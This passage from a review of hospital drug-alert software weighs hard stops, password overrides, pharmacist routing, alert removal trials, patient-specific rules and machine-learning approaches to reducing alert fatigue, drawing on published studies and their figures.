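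The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the benefit. A clinician in the control group who changed the order half an hour later, after the pharmacist called, would have counted as a failure, while one in the alert group who obtained the drug from the pharmacy half an hour later could have counted as a success.

The alert worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar think the effect may have started to wear off. Because clinicians could not simply close the alert and continue, the decline may also mean they had learned how to get the drug when they wanted it.

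#### Why the trial stopped

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians, because the alert seemed certain to work. It approved the trial on condition that researchers checked for harm every month. After six of the planned seven months, it stopped the trial because four patients in the alert group had not received drugs when they needed them. One got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it when it was needed to prevent infection. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

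Reviewers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. But those four were about 8 percent of the 52 patients whose clinicians saw the alert. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 2 to 19 percent.

The researchers looked for delays every month but did not review records for bleeding, so the trial measured the alert's risk but not its benefit to patients. It was also too small to show much benefit. Suppose that 3 in 100 patients who take both drugs have a serious bleed. If the alert had stopped half of the 52 patients from getting the combination, it would have prevented fewer than one bleed on average.

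This interaction was also a debatable choice for a near hard stop. The Partners committee had put it at level 2, where a prescriber could go ahead after giving a reason. Clinicians in Paterno's practices dropped one of the drugs after 93 of 208 such alerts (45 percent) involving double-strength tablets of the antibiotic. The 57 percent in Philadelphia came from hospital patients and used a different measure, so the two figures can't be compared closely. Still, a soft stop may achieve much of what the near hard stop did, with less risk of delay.

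### A password from the pharmacist

*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a milder form of blocking at Hokkaido University Hospital, a 936-bed hospital in Japan. Alerts appear for drug pairs that the manufacturers' package inserts warn against combining. To override an alert, a physician must call a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and enter it with a reason.

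Over one year, the software logged 1,449 of these alerts, many of them repeats. Some physicians clicked "cancel" to close the alert, found that they had cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others cancelled deliberately, then reconsidered, placed the same order again and asked for a password. A simple count of clicks would have recorded both as acceptances followed by overrides. Counting such same-day repeats once reduced the total to 531, and counting each combination of physician, patient and drug pair once reduced it to 170.

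Physicians cancelled 59 of the 170 orders and overrode the other 111 alerts, or 65 percent. The override rate for very severe interaction alerts at Leuven was higher, at 88 percent. Prescribers there must also enter a password, but they don't have to call anyone to get it. Having to call may have discouraged some overrides, but the two hospitals chose their interactions differently, and Leuven's figure was not similarly corrected for repeats.

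These overrides are hard to blame on inattention, because a physician who phones for a password has noticed the alert. Alerts of this type were also uncommon, at about one per 185 prescriptions even with repeats included. Prescribers can therefore knowingly override most of a group of interaction alerts, even when the alerts are few and each override takes effort.

It is less certain whether the physicians thought carefully about the danger. They could choose reasons from a menu, such as an emergency or a plan to adjust the dose, but nearly always chose "others", which Nasuhara and colleagues thought might reflect negligence. The researchers also assumed the pharmacists had explained the interaction, though the software recorded only that the pharmacists had issued the password.

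The most common overrides, 35 of the 111, were for a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats. Physicians cancelled only eight orders for that pair, but they cancelled ten of 17 orders for albumin tannate, a diarrhea drug, with an iron supplement, which Nasuhara and colleagues considered a low-risk pair. Physicians may have cancelled the less dangerous pair more often because the patient could easily do without one of the drugs.

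One of the researchers reviewed the patients' records, with follow-up of up to 28 months, and found no incidents from the overridden combinations. But with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be about 3 percent. The hospital also had no comparison group of physicians who could override without a password, so the study cannot show how many of the 59 cancellations the password caused.

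### Sending the alert to a pharmacist instead

A hospital can also use role tailoring to avoid interrupting the prescriber with an alert. The software sends the alert to the professional best placed to deal with it, often a pharmacist, who contacts the prescriber only if the problem seems real.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles about alert designs. They left out hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when they are free to choose. Only tailoring alerts to the clinician's role appeared to raise acceptance, while tiering alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding, and offering a button for common corrections did not.

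Their main comparison used 22 studies that searched patients' records for any change matching the advice. On average, prescribers accepted 39 percent of the advice in pop-ups and 62 percent of the advice that reached them in other ways, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.026). But only seven of the studies tested those other ways. In four of the seven, pharmacists received the alerts, which covered topics including antibiotic choice and doses for patients with weak kidneys. Two others used fax or mail, and in the last the prescriber asked for the check. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if hospitals sent their interaction alerts to pharmacists.

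Acceptance rates also measure something different when a pharmacist reviews the alerts and raises only some of them with the prescriber. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that physicians at Leuven accepted 79 percent of the recommendations pharmacists made after an override, but pharmacists made a recommendation in only about 3 percent of the cases they reviewed. Physicians therefore changed treatment after about 2.5 percent of the overridden alerts that pharmacists checked. If prescribers had seen all of those alerts a second time and changed treatment in the same cases, their override rate would have been about 97.5 percent.

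The arrangement is meant to filter out irrelevant alerts. Prescribers may therefore have accepted more because more of the advice was worth taking, without becoming more attentive or more willing to take advice. Hussain and colleagues suggest this, and add that a pharmacist may deliver advice more politely than a pop-up in red capital letters.

The way researchers measure acceptance also makes it harder to compare designs. Three studies in the review counted both clicks in the alert window and later changes in the patient's record. Counting the later changes raised acceptance from 26 to 41 percent in one study, from 40 to 66 percent in another, and from 18 to 47 percent in the third. Some prescribers had evidently closed the alert and then followed its advice. Others might have made the change without any alert, and researchers cannot distinguish the two groups from the record. A hospital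 that measured acceptance of its tiered pop-ups by clicks and of its pharmacists' advice from records would probably find the pharmacists more effective even if both worked equally well.

Sending alerts to pharmacists also moves the work instead of removing it. Pharmacists override most of the alerts they already get, and there is no obvious reason they would be immune to fatigue. Their advantage is that checking drugs is their main job, whereas a prescriber on a ward round is usually doing something else.

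### When should software block an order?

Supporters of hard stops can point to the 145 overrides in the Brigham clinics. Prescribers saw a correct warning about a combination that experts had ruled out, and in five cases out of six they went ahead. A block protects the patient whether the prescriber is tired, distrustful or mistaken, so a hospital can use one without knowing why prescribers override alerts.

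Few interactions are dangerous for every patient. The Partners committee blocked so few pairs that hard stops made up 0.4 percent of interaction alerts in Paterno's count. Such a short list leaves prescribers free to override nearly all of a hospital's serious alerts, but blocking many more would delay treatment for patients who need it. At Leuven, prescribers overrode about 34,000 very severe interaction alerts over roughly two years. Requiring a call to the pharmacy for each would have meant more than 40 calls a day, many of them about patients who were only switching from one anticoagulant to another.

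Those who would let prescribers override any alert argue that only the person treating the patient can weigh the danger of a combination against the danger of withholding it. The Philadelphia trial supports them, since a rule that seemed obviously right to the ethics board delayed treatment that four patients needed. The physicians in Hokkaido also judged about two-thirds of the combinations worth giving, and the researchers found no harm.

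However, the Philadelphia clinicians could call the pharmacy at any time. The delays may have been due as much to the design of that alert as to blocking in general. Its wording was forbidding, it told clinicians to stop one drug before they could start the other, and nothing ensured that a patient who needed treatment got it the same day. A hard stop that connected the clinician directly to a pharmacist, or let a senior doctor approve the order at once, might have avoided some of the delays, but no trial has tested this.

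A 2018 review of hard stops by Powers and colleagues, which covered many uses besides drug interactions, found that they often changed what clinicians did. It also found delays in care, extra alerts, and clinicians who worked around the stops. These workarounds can leave a patient worse off than a soft stop would, for instance if a prescriber orders the drug by phone and the software never checks it. TechTarget quotes the review's finding that clinicians accepted hard stops well in two studies, one of which attributed this to how rarely the alerts appeared. The reviewers recommended testing each hard stop for possible harm and involving clinicians in its design.

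Blocking therefore seems easiest to justify for pairs such as sildenafil with a nitrate, where the danger is immediate and the patient can safely go without one of the drugs. It is much harder to justify for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, where the danger builds over days and a blood test can catch it. With that pair, the usual failure is that prescribers promise to monitor the patient and then don't. A soft stop that orders the clotting test unless the prescriber cancels it would address this.

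## Does removing alerts make the remaining ones work better?

Switching off alerts nearly always reduces their number, but few hospitals have checked whether prescribers then respond better to the alerts that remain. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Dutch intensive care units, where patients received fewer dangerous drug combinations. The trial is weaker evidence about prescribers' attention, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts to remove.

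Some studies of alert removal count alerts, and others calculate the override rate. To show whether the removed alerts had been reducing prescribers' attention, a study must compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the removal.

Suppose a ward's software shows 100 interaction alerts a week, ten of which point to a real danger. Prescribers heed five of those ten and override everything else. The hospital then switches off 60 alerts, with one of three results:

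| | Alerts | Real dangers among them | Real dangers heeded | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| After, attention unchanged | 40 | 10 | 5 | 87.5% |
| After, attention improved | 40 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| After, attention unchanged but two true alerts lost | 40 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The number of alerts and the override rate fall in all three cases, but prescribers catch more dangerous orders only if their attention improves. If the hospital switches off two true alerts by mistake, the override rate still falls, even though one more dangerous order goes through each week.

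### What most hospitals have measured

Van Dort, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing clinical decision support alerts in electronic medical records*, looked for published accounts of how hospitals choose and adjust their alerts. They found only eight papers from a period of more than ten years, seven of them about medication alerts. All eight described a committee drawn from several professions. Six evaluated the changes, and five of those reported fewer alerts, which is unsurprising because switching alerts off usually reduces their number. The researchers could not determine which strategies worked best.

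Individual programs tend to report the same kind of result. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, by Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), describes a panel at one medical center that reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity grade of 99. St. Jude's *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019) describes a similar effort at a children's hospital in Memphis, Tennessee, where staff suppressed some interaction alerts and used patients' data to filter others. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a review, reports that these changes reduced interruptive interaction alerts by 40 percent.

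Some published figures are only forecasts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a study of overridden severe alerts in Jeddah, recommended refining 14 alerts and turning off four, and estimated that these changes would eliminate 32 percent of the irrelevant alerts.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a more recent program, which began with a survey of a hospital's physicians about 35 kinds of alert. The three they disliked most were, in order, a notice that it was too late in the day for pharmacists to check a prescription, a warning that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with many drugs, and a message that only identified a drug as powerful. The hospital removed the last two because it judged them unimportant for safety.

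A hospital can test fairly cleanly whether alert volume matters by removing administrative messages and leaving the dose and interaction alerts unchanged. It would then need to compare how physicians responded to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied Boston-area practices where experts had already cut back the interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts over three years, a far higher rate than in most systems. But reviewers judged nearly a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate, so even after years of cuts, some prescribers still dismissed warnings they should have heeded.

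### The same alerts, before and after

Simpao, Ahumada and Desai (2015) make a more useful comparison in *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules*. Staff at a children's hospital built a dashboard that displayed the hospital's medication alerts and overrides. With its help, a committee switched off irrelevant interaction rules in three rounds. The researchers analyzed about 2.4 million medication alerts from three years. Pharmacists' override rate for interaction alerts that the hospital had not changed fell from 93 to 86 percent.

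Pharmacists accepted about 7 of every 100 unchanged alerts before the hospital removed others, and about 14 afterward. The automatic fall in the ward example cannot explain this rise, because the comparison leaves out the removed alerts. Acceptance should rise if the irrelevant alerts had been using up pharmacists' attention or trust.

But this was one hospital with no comparison group, and its staff, its patients and the drugs they took could all have changed over three years. A lower override rate also doesn't show that the pharmacists were accepting the right alerts. And the result may not apply to prescribers. Pharmacists check orders from many prescribers and see alerts all day, so they may benefit more from having fewer alerts.

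### The Dutch intensive care trial

Some drug combinations are more dangerous in intensive care because patients' kidneys and livers often work poorly, but staff watch these patients continuously and can catch many harmful effects early. Most Dutch hospitals take their alerts from a national drug database that was first designed for outpatients. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, set out a plan to test alerts chosen for intensive care instead.

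A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists first chose interactions from the database, based on their frequency in intensive care and their severity rating in the database, and judged whether each was relevant. The panel answered an online questionnaire and then met to discuss the results. An interaction counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid it, or if it required monitoring beyond what intensive care patients normally get. The software would stop showing alerts for interactions the panel judged irrelevant. Units that already had alerts would keep their existing settings for interactions the panel had not assessed.

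The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all nine units switched to the new alerts one at a time, a month apart, in random order. The researchers could compare each unit with itself before the switch and with units that had not yet switched. Bakker and colleagues chose this design because they thought it unethical to withhold alerts from doctors who were used to them.

The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, covered 9,887 patients. The researchers counted how many high-risk combinations patients received. The average fell from 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch to 26.2 after it, a drop of 26 percent. After adjustment for differences between units and between patients, the estimated reduction was 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 18 percent.

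This outcome is more informative than an override rate, because switching off false alerts does not automatically change it. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, also reports that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations and that patients had shorter stays in intensive care. According to the trial's plan, monitoring counted as proper if the record contained at least one recommended measure, such as a blood test, an electrocardiogram or a change of dose.

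#### Was it attention?

Physicians in five of the units had worked with interaction alerts for at least four years, so the trial removed alerts there. The other four units had none, so the trial added them. A fall in dangerous combinations in those four would show that well-chosen alerts are better than none, but it would not be evidence about alert fatigue.

The overall result could come entirely from the four units that gained alerts. If all nine units counted equally, a 27 percent fall in those four and no change in the other five would average out to a 12 percent fall. Most of the benefit could instead have come from the units that lost irrelevant alerts. Separate results for the two groups would help settle this, although each group would be small.

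A researcher also trained the physicians in every unit, and before the new alerts began, each unit received two reports comparing its use of interacting drugs with that of other units. A physician who learns that their unit gives more risky combinations than others may become more careful regardless of what the software shows.

A hospital may not need to know the cause to decide what to do. Units that adopted the shorter list gave fewer dangerous combinations, and nothing in the results suggests that dropping the other alerts made care less safe. The researchers have published lists of the combinations that do and don't need alerts in intensive care. Tinka Bakker, who led the work, described adapting the alerts as an easy improvement (Medical Xpress, 2024).

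### Quieter alerts instead of fewer

Hospitals can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. In 2016, a large Seoul hospital introduced software that showed all medication alerts as a line of text below the order. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 of its doctors for 18 months. The doctors received 2.7 million alerts, of which 57 percent concerned doses and only 3 percent interactions.

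The override rate in the log was 61.9 percent, though the log misses orders that doctors cancel and then place again. After about a year the rate began to rise. On average, a doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

This is consistent with alert fatigue, and suggests that alerts can lose their effect even when they don't interrupt. But the number of alerts per order also rose after the first year, and Cha and colleagues did not judge whether overrides were appropriate. If the additional alerts were less relevant, doctors would have had good reason to override more of them.

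### Which alerts can safely go?

People who work with alerts rarely agree on which ones to remove. In October 2005, physicians at the Rotterdam hospital that van der Sijs studied overrode 1,963 interaction alerts of 86 kinds. For a study published in 2008, she selected 24 common kinds, which accounted for 72 percent of these overrides, and asked 18 physicians and six hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn each one off for everybody.

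There was no alert that all 24 people agreed to turn off. The most agreement was on an alert about insulin with certain beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, which 13 would have turned off. At least half the group agreed to turn off only two others. Those three alerts produced 244 overrides that month, so turning them off would have removed about 12 percent of the interaction overrides.

The groups differed widely in how much they wanted to remove. Each group had six members, who gave 144 answers in all:

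| Group | Answers in favor of turning the alert off for everyone |
|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacists | 64 (44%) |
| Internal medicine | 42 (29%) |
| Cardiology | 34 (24%) |
| Surgery | 5 (3%) |

The alert about combining potassium supplements with potassium-saving diuretics, which can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, shows why. All six pharmacists and four of the six internal medicine physicians would have turned the alert off, but only one cardiologist and none of the surgeons agreed. Internal medicine physicians routinely measure potassium in hospital patients, whereas the surgeons admitted that they did not. So the alert was mostly a nuisance on some wards and a useful safeguard on others, but the software could only turn it off for the whole hospital.

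Some of the reasons people gave for removing alerts were also weak. Physicians often said they already knew about the interaction or never acted on the alert. Van der Sijs points out that many prescribing errors are slips by busy or interrupted doctors, and knowing about an interaction does not prevent a slip. Residents, who generally have less experience than specialists, wanted to remove more alerts than specialists did.

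People were more willing to turn off alerts that physicians often overrode, but their willingness was unrelated to the alerts' severity grades in the national database. A hospital that removes its most overridden alerts may therefore remove familiar warnings that are still serious.

#### A cut that missed half the patients at risk

All 24 people wanted to keep the general alert about combining drugs that prolong the QT interval. Physicians had overridden it 154 times that month. After complaints about this kind of alert, the editors of the Dutch national database cut the list of drugs that triggered it from 30 to 20 in May 2007. They relied on expert opinion and did not measure the effect on patients.

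Van der Sijs tested the new rules on the records of 49 patients whose physicians had overridden the old alert. Electrocardiograms showed that 15 of these patients were at increased risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The new rules would have produced an alert for 23 of the 49, including only 7 of the 15 at risk.

The new rules would have removed 53 percent of the alerts and missed 53 percent of the patients at risk, about what would be expected from removing alerts at random. The positive predictive value therefore stayed almost the same, at 31 percent under the old rules and 30 percent under the new ones. The new rules were based only on which drugs were involved, but a patient's risk also depends on age, sex, potassium level and heart disease.

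The sample was small and included only patients with electrocardiograms from before and after the override, who tended to have more risk factors. But the editors had made the change for a whole country with less evidence than this.

### Lawsuits, vendors and staff

Hospitals may also leave alerts on for fear of being sued. Van der Sijs warned that turning off alerts without proper study could lead to negligence claims if a patient suffered harm that an alert might have prevented. A court would easily understand such a claim, because the software could have given a warning and somebody had chosen to turn it off. The inquest into Gillian Peacock's death, for example, drew attention to an interaction alert that the hospital had left off.

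Keeping every alert can also create legal risks. An injured patient could claim that the hospital knew its prescribers were dismissing nine alerts in ten and did nothing. Alerts can also expose the prescriber to liability, because the software records that a warning appeared. In the British case of methotrexate and trimethoprim, a doctor ignored an alert, and the doctor's own defense organization admitted a breach of duty. Keeping a poor alert may therefore shift some of the blame to the prescriber without making the patient safer.

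Ridgely and Greenberg found almost no case law on interaction alerts, so courts have had little chance to weigh these arguments. A hospital that turns off an alert is probably in a stronger legal position if it can show that experts reviewed the alert, wrote down their reasons and checked what happened afterward. The published Dutch lists could support that decision in intensive care, though less so on other wards.

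Vendors' settings are another obstacle. ASHP (2015), the US society of hospital pharmacists, noted that hospitals can usually do little to change the wording or severity of alerts that come from a vendor's drug database. Hospitals have more freedom with rules they write themselves, but they need skilled staff to write and maintain them.

Many hospitals don't have such staff. The Netherlands has a national working group that grades interactions and recommends how to handle them, but in many other countries vendors and individual hospitals do this work. McGreevey (2020) gathered advice on managing alerts from four US institutions because the US had no comprehensive plan for reducing alert fatigue.

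### Cuts that need less judgment

Hospitals can remove some alerts without deciding that an interaction is harmless. For example, they can stop repeating an alert that the same clinician has already answered for the same patient. Repeats for the same patient made up about 70 percent of the overridden interaction alerts in the three Boston intensive care units after the switch to Epic.

Hiding repeat alerts would probably change few orders, since clinicians in the New York clinics almost never accepted a drug alert they had already overridden. But a repeat can matter if the patient's condition has changed. For example, a potassium alert is more urgent if the patient's level has risen since the doctor last dismissed it. A safer rule would hide a repeat only until the dose changes, a relevant test result worsens or another clinician takes over.

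Software can also show an alert when the prescriber has already taken the precaution it describes. In Rotterdam, van der Sijs examined 749 alerts about drugs that patients should take hours apart, such as iron and certain antibiotics. In 17 percent of cases, the prescriber had already scheduled the doses far enough apart, but the software did not check the times.

The software also did not check whether patients had started a diuretic before or after an ACE inhibitor (a type of blood pressure drug, such as captopril), although the national database recorded which order was dangerous. Physicians overrode this alert 312 times in October 2005, more than the three least popular alerts combined. Some of those overrides may have involved the dangerous order, so fixing the rule would be safer than switching it off.

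#### Allergies that the patient seems to have outlived

Hospitals can also remove some allergy alerts fairly safely, because a patient may have taken the drug without trouble since the allergy was recorded. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. The prescribed drug matched the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7 percent of the alerts, and the rest concerned related drugs.

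In 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts for this reason. The lower figure is much easier to defend because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy appeared in the record. The higher figure also includes patients who had received it only before then, and for some of them, that earlier dose may have caused the allergic reaction.

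Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, because the researchers knew that staff had given it but did not check the notes for reactions. More than half of all the alerts were for patients who later received the drug again under a new order. That is reassuring, but prescribers may have placed some of those orders by overriding another alert. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a hospital suppresses these alerts.

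Prescribers also seem to have paid little attention to the alerts. They overrode 98.9 percent when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 percent when there was no record of this. The two rates should differ more if prescribers were considering tolerance. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to get past them.

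Removing every alert with an earlier dose would therefore leave the override rate almost unchanged at first, which would make the hospital a good place to test whether attention recovers. If prescribers then began to accept more of the remaining 30,000 alerts a year, the arithmetic effect of removing the others could not explain the change.

#### Broken alerts

Audits can find alerts that go off at the wrong time or reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined hospital alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, from January to June 2023, excluding interaction and allergy alerts. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of the overrides.

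The most common alert told staff that nobody had verified which drugs a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share the job of checking these drugs, and the alert often appeared because a physician had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, was triggered by old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission.

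An alert can also become a nuisance without any change to the software. The number of alerts about missing infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the Mayo Clinic ended universal masking. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic. An audit of past alerts would not have predicted the rise, so hospitals need to keep tracking how often alerts appear.

Hospitals cannot always remove the bad alerts they find. Four of the eight alerts with steady high volumes existed to meet regulatory or documentation requirements. The audit also required a team of five, who met every two weeks, and a panel of more than 30 experts. Al Wahsh and colleagues explain how to find faulty alerts but do not report whether staff responded better to other alerts afterward.

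Interaction alerts seem to be similarly concentrated, since 24 of the 86 kinds in Rotterdam accounted for almost three-quarters of the overrides. A hospital with few staff could start by checking the dozen or so alerts that appear most often for faults, before debating whether the interactions matter.

### Safe defaults instead of warnings

Hospitals can sometimes use defaults to prevent an error before an alert is needed. A default is a value, such as a usual dose, that the software fills in or offers first and the prescriber can change. Unlike a warning, a default can prevent an error even when the prescriber pays no attention, because the safe value will usually stay in place.

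Wang (2026) tested two defaults in the outpatient clinics of a Chinese teaching hospital, using records from October 2022 to July 2026. One filled in a cautious, low dose. The other moved the route (such as by mouth or by injection) recommended in the drug's package insert to the top of a menu. Dose errors immediately fell by 39.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 58 percent), and route errors fell by 46.3 percent (21 to 64 percent).

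It is less certain whether these gains lasted. After the change, dose errors rose by about 0.9 percent a month and route errors by about 2.5 percent. At those rates, dose errors would return to their earlier level in more than four years and route errors in about two. The trend in route errors was significantly worse than before the default, but the difference was no longer significant once Wang adjusted for seasonal patterns. The change in the trend for dose errors was not significant with or without that adjustment.

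The estimates for dose errors also depend heavily on what was happening beforehand. Wang reports that the monthly trend after the default was 1.062 times the trend before it, which gives the earlier trend:

earlier monthly trend = 1.009 / 1.062 = 0.95

Dose errors therefore seem to have already been falling by about 5 percent a month. If they had kept falling at that rate, the hospital would have reached the same level in about eight months without the default. Such a steep fall seldom lasts, and the estimate is imprecise. But with no comparison hospital, nobody can say how many errors the default prevented over the whole period.

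Defaults can also cause errors. A low default dose protects patients from overdoses but may be too weak for some. Physicians interviewed for *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* worried about this with order sets (prepared groups of orders for a common condition), and one feared that doctors would not check the maximum dose and would give too little. The phenytoin error described earlier happened because the software preselected three doses a day. A bad default can affect every patient whose doctor doesn't notice it, so hospitals need to check defaults at least as carefully as alerts.

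Defaults suit dose errors better than interactions, because software can suggest a usual dose more easily than it can choose between two drugs that a patient needs. But when an interaction depends on timing, software could fill in suitable times for both drugs, which could prevent many errors without an alert. Even after training and feedback in Rotterdam, physicians ordered unsuitable times in about 80 percent of the cases that van der Sijs evaluated. Nurses corrected many of these orders, but patients still received the drugs too close together more than a third of the time.

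## Can software choose better which alerts to show?

A table of drug pairs leaves out most of the information a hospital has about a patient. Software that uses this information can show fewer and more relevant alerts. Training software to hide the alerts that prescribers usually dismiss is riskier, because some of those dismissals are mistakes. Some machine-learning systems raise alerts on very few orders, and one has reduced treatment errors, but no trial has yet shown that these systems prevent injuries.

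### Rules that use the patient's record

The pharmacists at Erlangen counted an alert about candesartan and spironolactone as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Software could check the potassium itself before it shows the alert. A rule for this pair might have five steps (the cutoffs are only illustrations):

1. If the two courses of treatment do not overlap, show nothing.
2. If the latest potassium result is above 5.0 millimoles per liter, or the kidneys are working at less than half the normal rate, interrupt the prescriber.
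3. If the patient has taken both drugs at the same doses for at least a month, and had a normal potassium result during that time, show nothing.
4. For everyone else, let the order through and add a potassium test for one week later, which the prescriber can cancel.
5. If any later result is above 5.0 while the patient is on both drugs, alert the prescriber then.

Suppose 100 patients have both drugs on their lists. Twenty have already stopped one of them, ten have high potassium or poor kidney function, 40 have taken both for months with normal results, and 30 are just starting the combination. A basic rule interrupts prescribers for all 100 patients, while this one interrupts them only for the ten with high potassium or poor kidney function, and again later for any patient whose potassium rises.

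The second step has to come before the third, because otherwise a patient who tolerated the drugs last month but has high potassium today would set off no alert. The fourth and fifth steps deal with the objection that potassium can rise after a normal test, without relying on the prescriber to remember a promise to monitor.

When information is missing, a basic rule shows too many alerts, but a patient-specific rule may show none when it should. For example, if the software treated a missing potassium test as normal, it would show no alert for untested patients. As with the allergy alerts that Masud and colleagues studied, an earlier dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, so the potassium rule also requires a test result.

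Dose rules can be adapted in the same way. The review *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* lists a German program from 2010 that warns only when a dose is more than 30 percent above the maximum for that patient. If weak kidneys lowered a patient's maximum from 1,000 to 500 milligrams, the warning would appear above 650 milligrams. The review also lists a Dutch study that compared patient-specific rules with conventional checks. It counted alerts and pharmacists' interventions but not injuries.

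### Training software on overrides

A hospital can train a model on its own alert log instead of writing rules by hand. The log records whether the prescriber overrode each past alert. The model learns from these records to estimate the probability that a prescriber will override a new alert, using facts such as the drug, the patient's age and the prescriber's specialty. The hospital then hides alerts with a probability above a cutoff such as 90 percent.

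*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes the first part of this process at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The researchers used 6,453 prescriptions that had set off alerts about a drug and the patient's diseases, not about doses or interactions. They trained several kinds of model on 80 percent of the prescriptions and tested them on the rest. A neural network predicted the physicians' responses very well, but that doesn't show whether the responses were right.

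Suppose a hospital has two interaction alerts, A and B, and each appears 100 times:

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 20 | 10 |
| Real dangers heeded | 5 | 10 |
| False alerts heeded | 0 | 20 |
| Total overridden | 95 | 70 |

A model with a 90 percent cutoff hides alert A. The model's predictions are right 95 percent of the time, and the hospital's override rate falls from 82.5 to 70 percent. But A was the more accurate alert. Prescribers now get no warning about 20 of the 30 real dangers, and they heed 10 true warnings instead of 15.

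The records Park and colleagues reviewed in Seoul show that this could happen with real alerts. In that sample of mostly dose alerts, 14 of the 200 logged as overridden were relevant, as were 14 of the 182 logged as heeded. A model that perfectly predicted which alerts would be logged as overridden, and hid them, would have hidden about half of all the alerts and half of the relevant ones, which is no better than hiding alerts at random.

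Better records of what physicians did would help only partly. If the log had also counted reissued orders as overrides, a model that predicted overrides perfectly would have shown 27 alerts, 13 of them relevant. This set would have been far more accurate than the original alerts, but the model would have hidden the other 15 relevant ones. The sample consisted of frequently overridden alerts, so overrides may be a better guide across a hospital's full range of alerts.

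A model can also learn which prescribers tend to override alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 medication alerts in an emergency department. Residents overrode 64 percent of them and faculty physicians 56 percent. A model that used the prescriber's rank to predict overrides would tend to hide more alerts from residents, who have less experience.

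### Overrides as preferences

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a way around this problem. They compare overrides to the human choices that AI companies use to train chatbots. People pick the better of two answers, and a model learns to score answers the way people do. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options. Singh and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and developed the idea while using such software in chronic disease care.

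They give each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The chance that a clinician accepts a recommendation is then:

P(accept) = σ(β × (value of recommendation − value of usual alternative)), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a recommendation is better than the alternative by one unit. A highly capable clinician with a β of 3 accepts it 95 percent of the time, while a less capable one with a β of 0.3 accepts it 57 percent of the time. An override by the less capable clinician is therefore much weaker evidence that the recommendation was bad, and the model gives it less weight.

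In an example of what Singh and colleagues call "suppression bias", 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good recommendation to start a heart failure drug because they have little experience with it. A model that gives all 50 responses equal weight would stop making the recommendation. If we treat the model's calculation as a weighted vote, the 15 clinicians who accept the recommendation can outvote the other 35 only if each of their votes counts more than 2.3 times as much.

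The software's weak point is that it estimates clinicians' capability from how well its current model predicts their choices, then uses that estimate to update the model. If most clinicians share a bad habit, the software could rate them as capable and the few who disagree as incapable. Singh and colleagues recognize this and propose rejecting a model if its preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires separating the effect of a decision from the effect of how ill the patient was, which is difficult with ordinary records.

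They also point out that once a model hides a recommendation, clinicians no longer respond to it, so the model gets no responses from which to correct a mistake. They propose to keep showing some low-ranked recommendations and to track what the software has stopped recommending, but they have not yet published results. The proposal may also work poorly for dose and interaction alerts, which Singh and colleagues describe as one-time events with little context and no follow-up. Injuries after overridden alerts are also rare, so a hospital would need a very large number of cases to notice that its model was hiding the wrong alerts.

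#### What the model should learn instead

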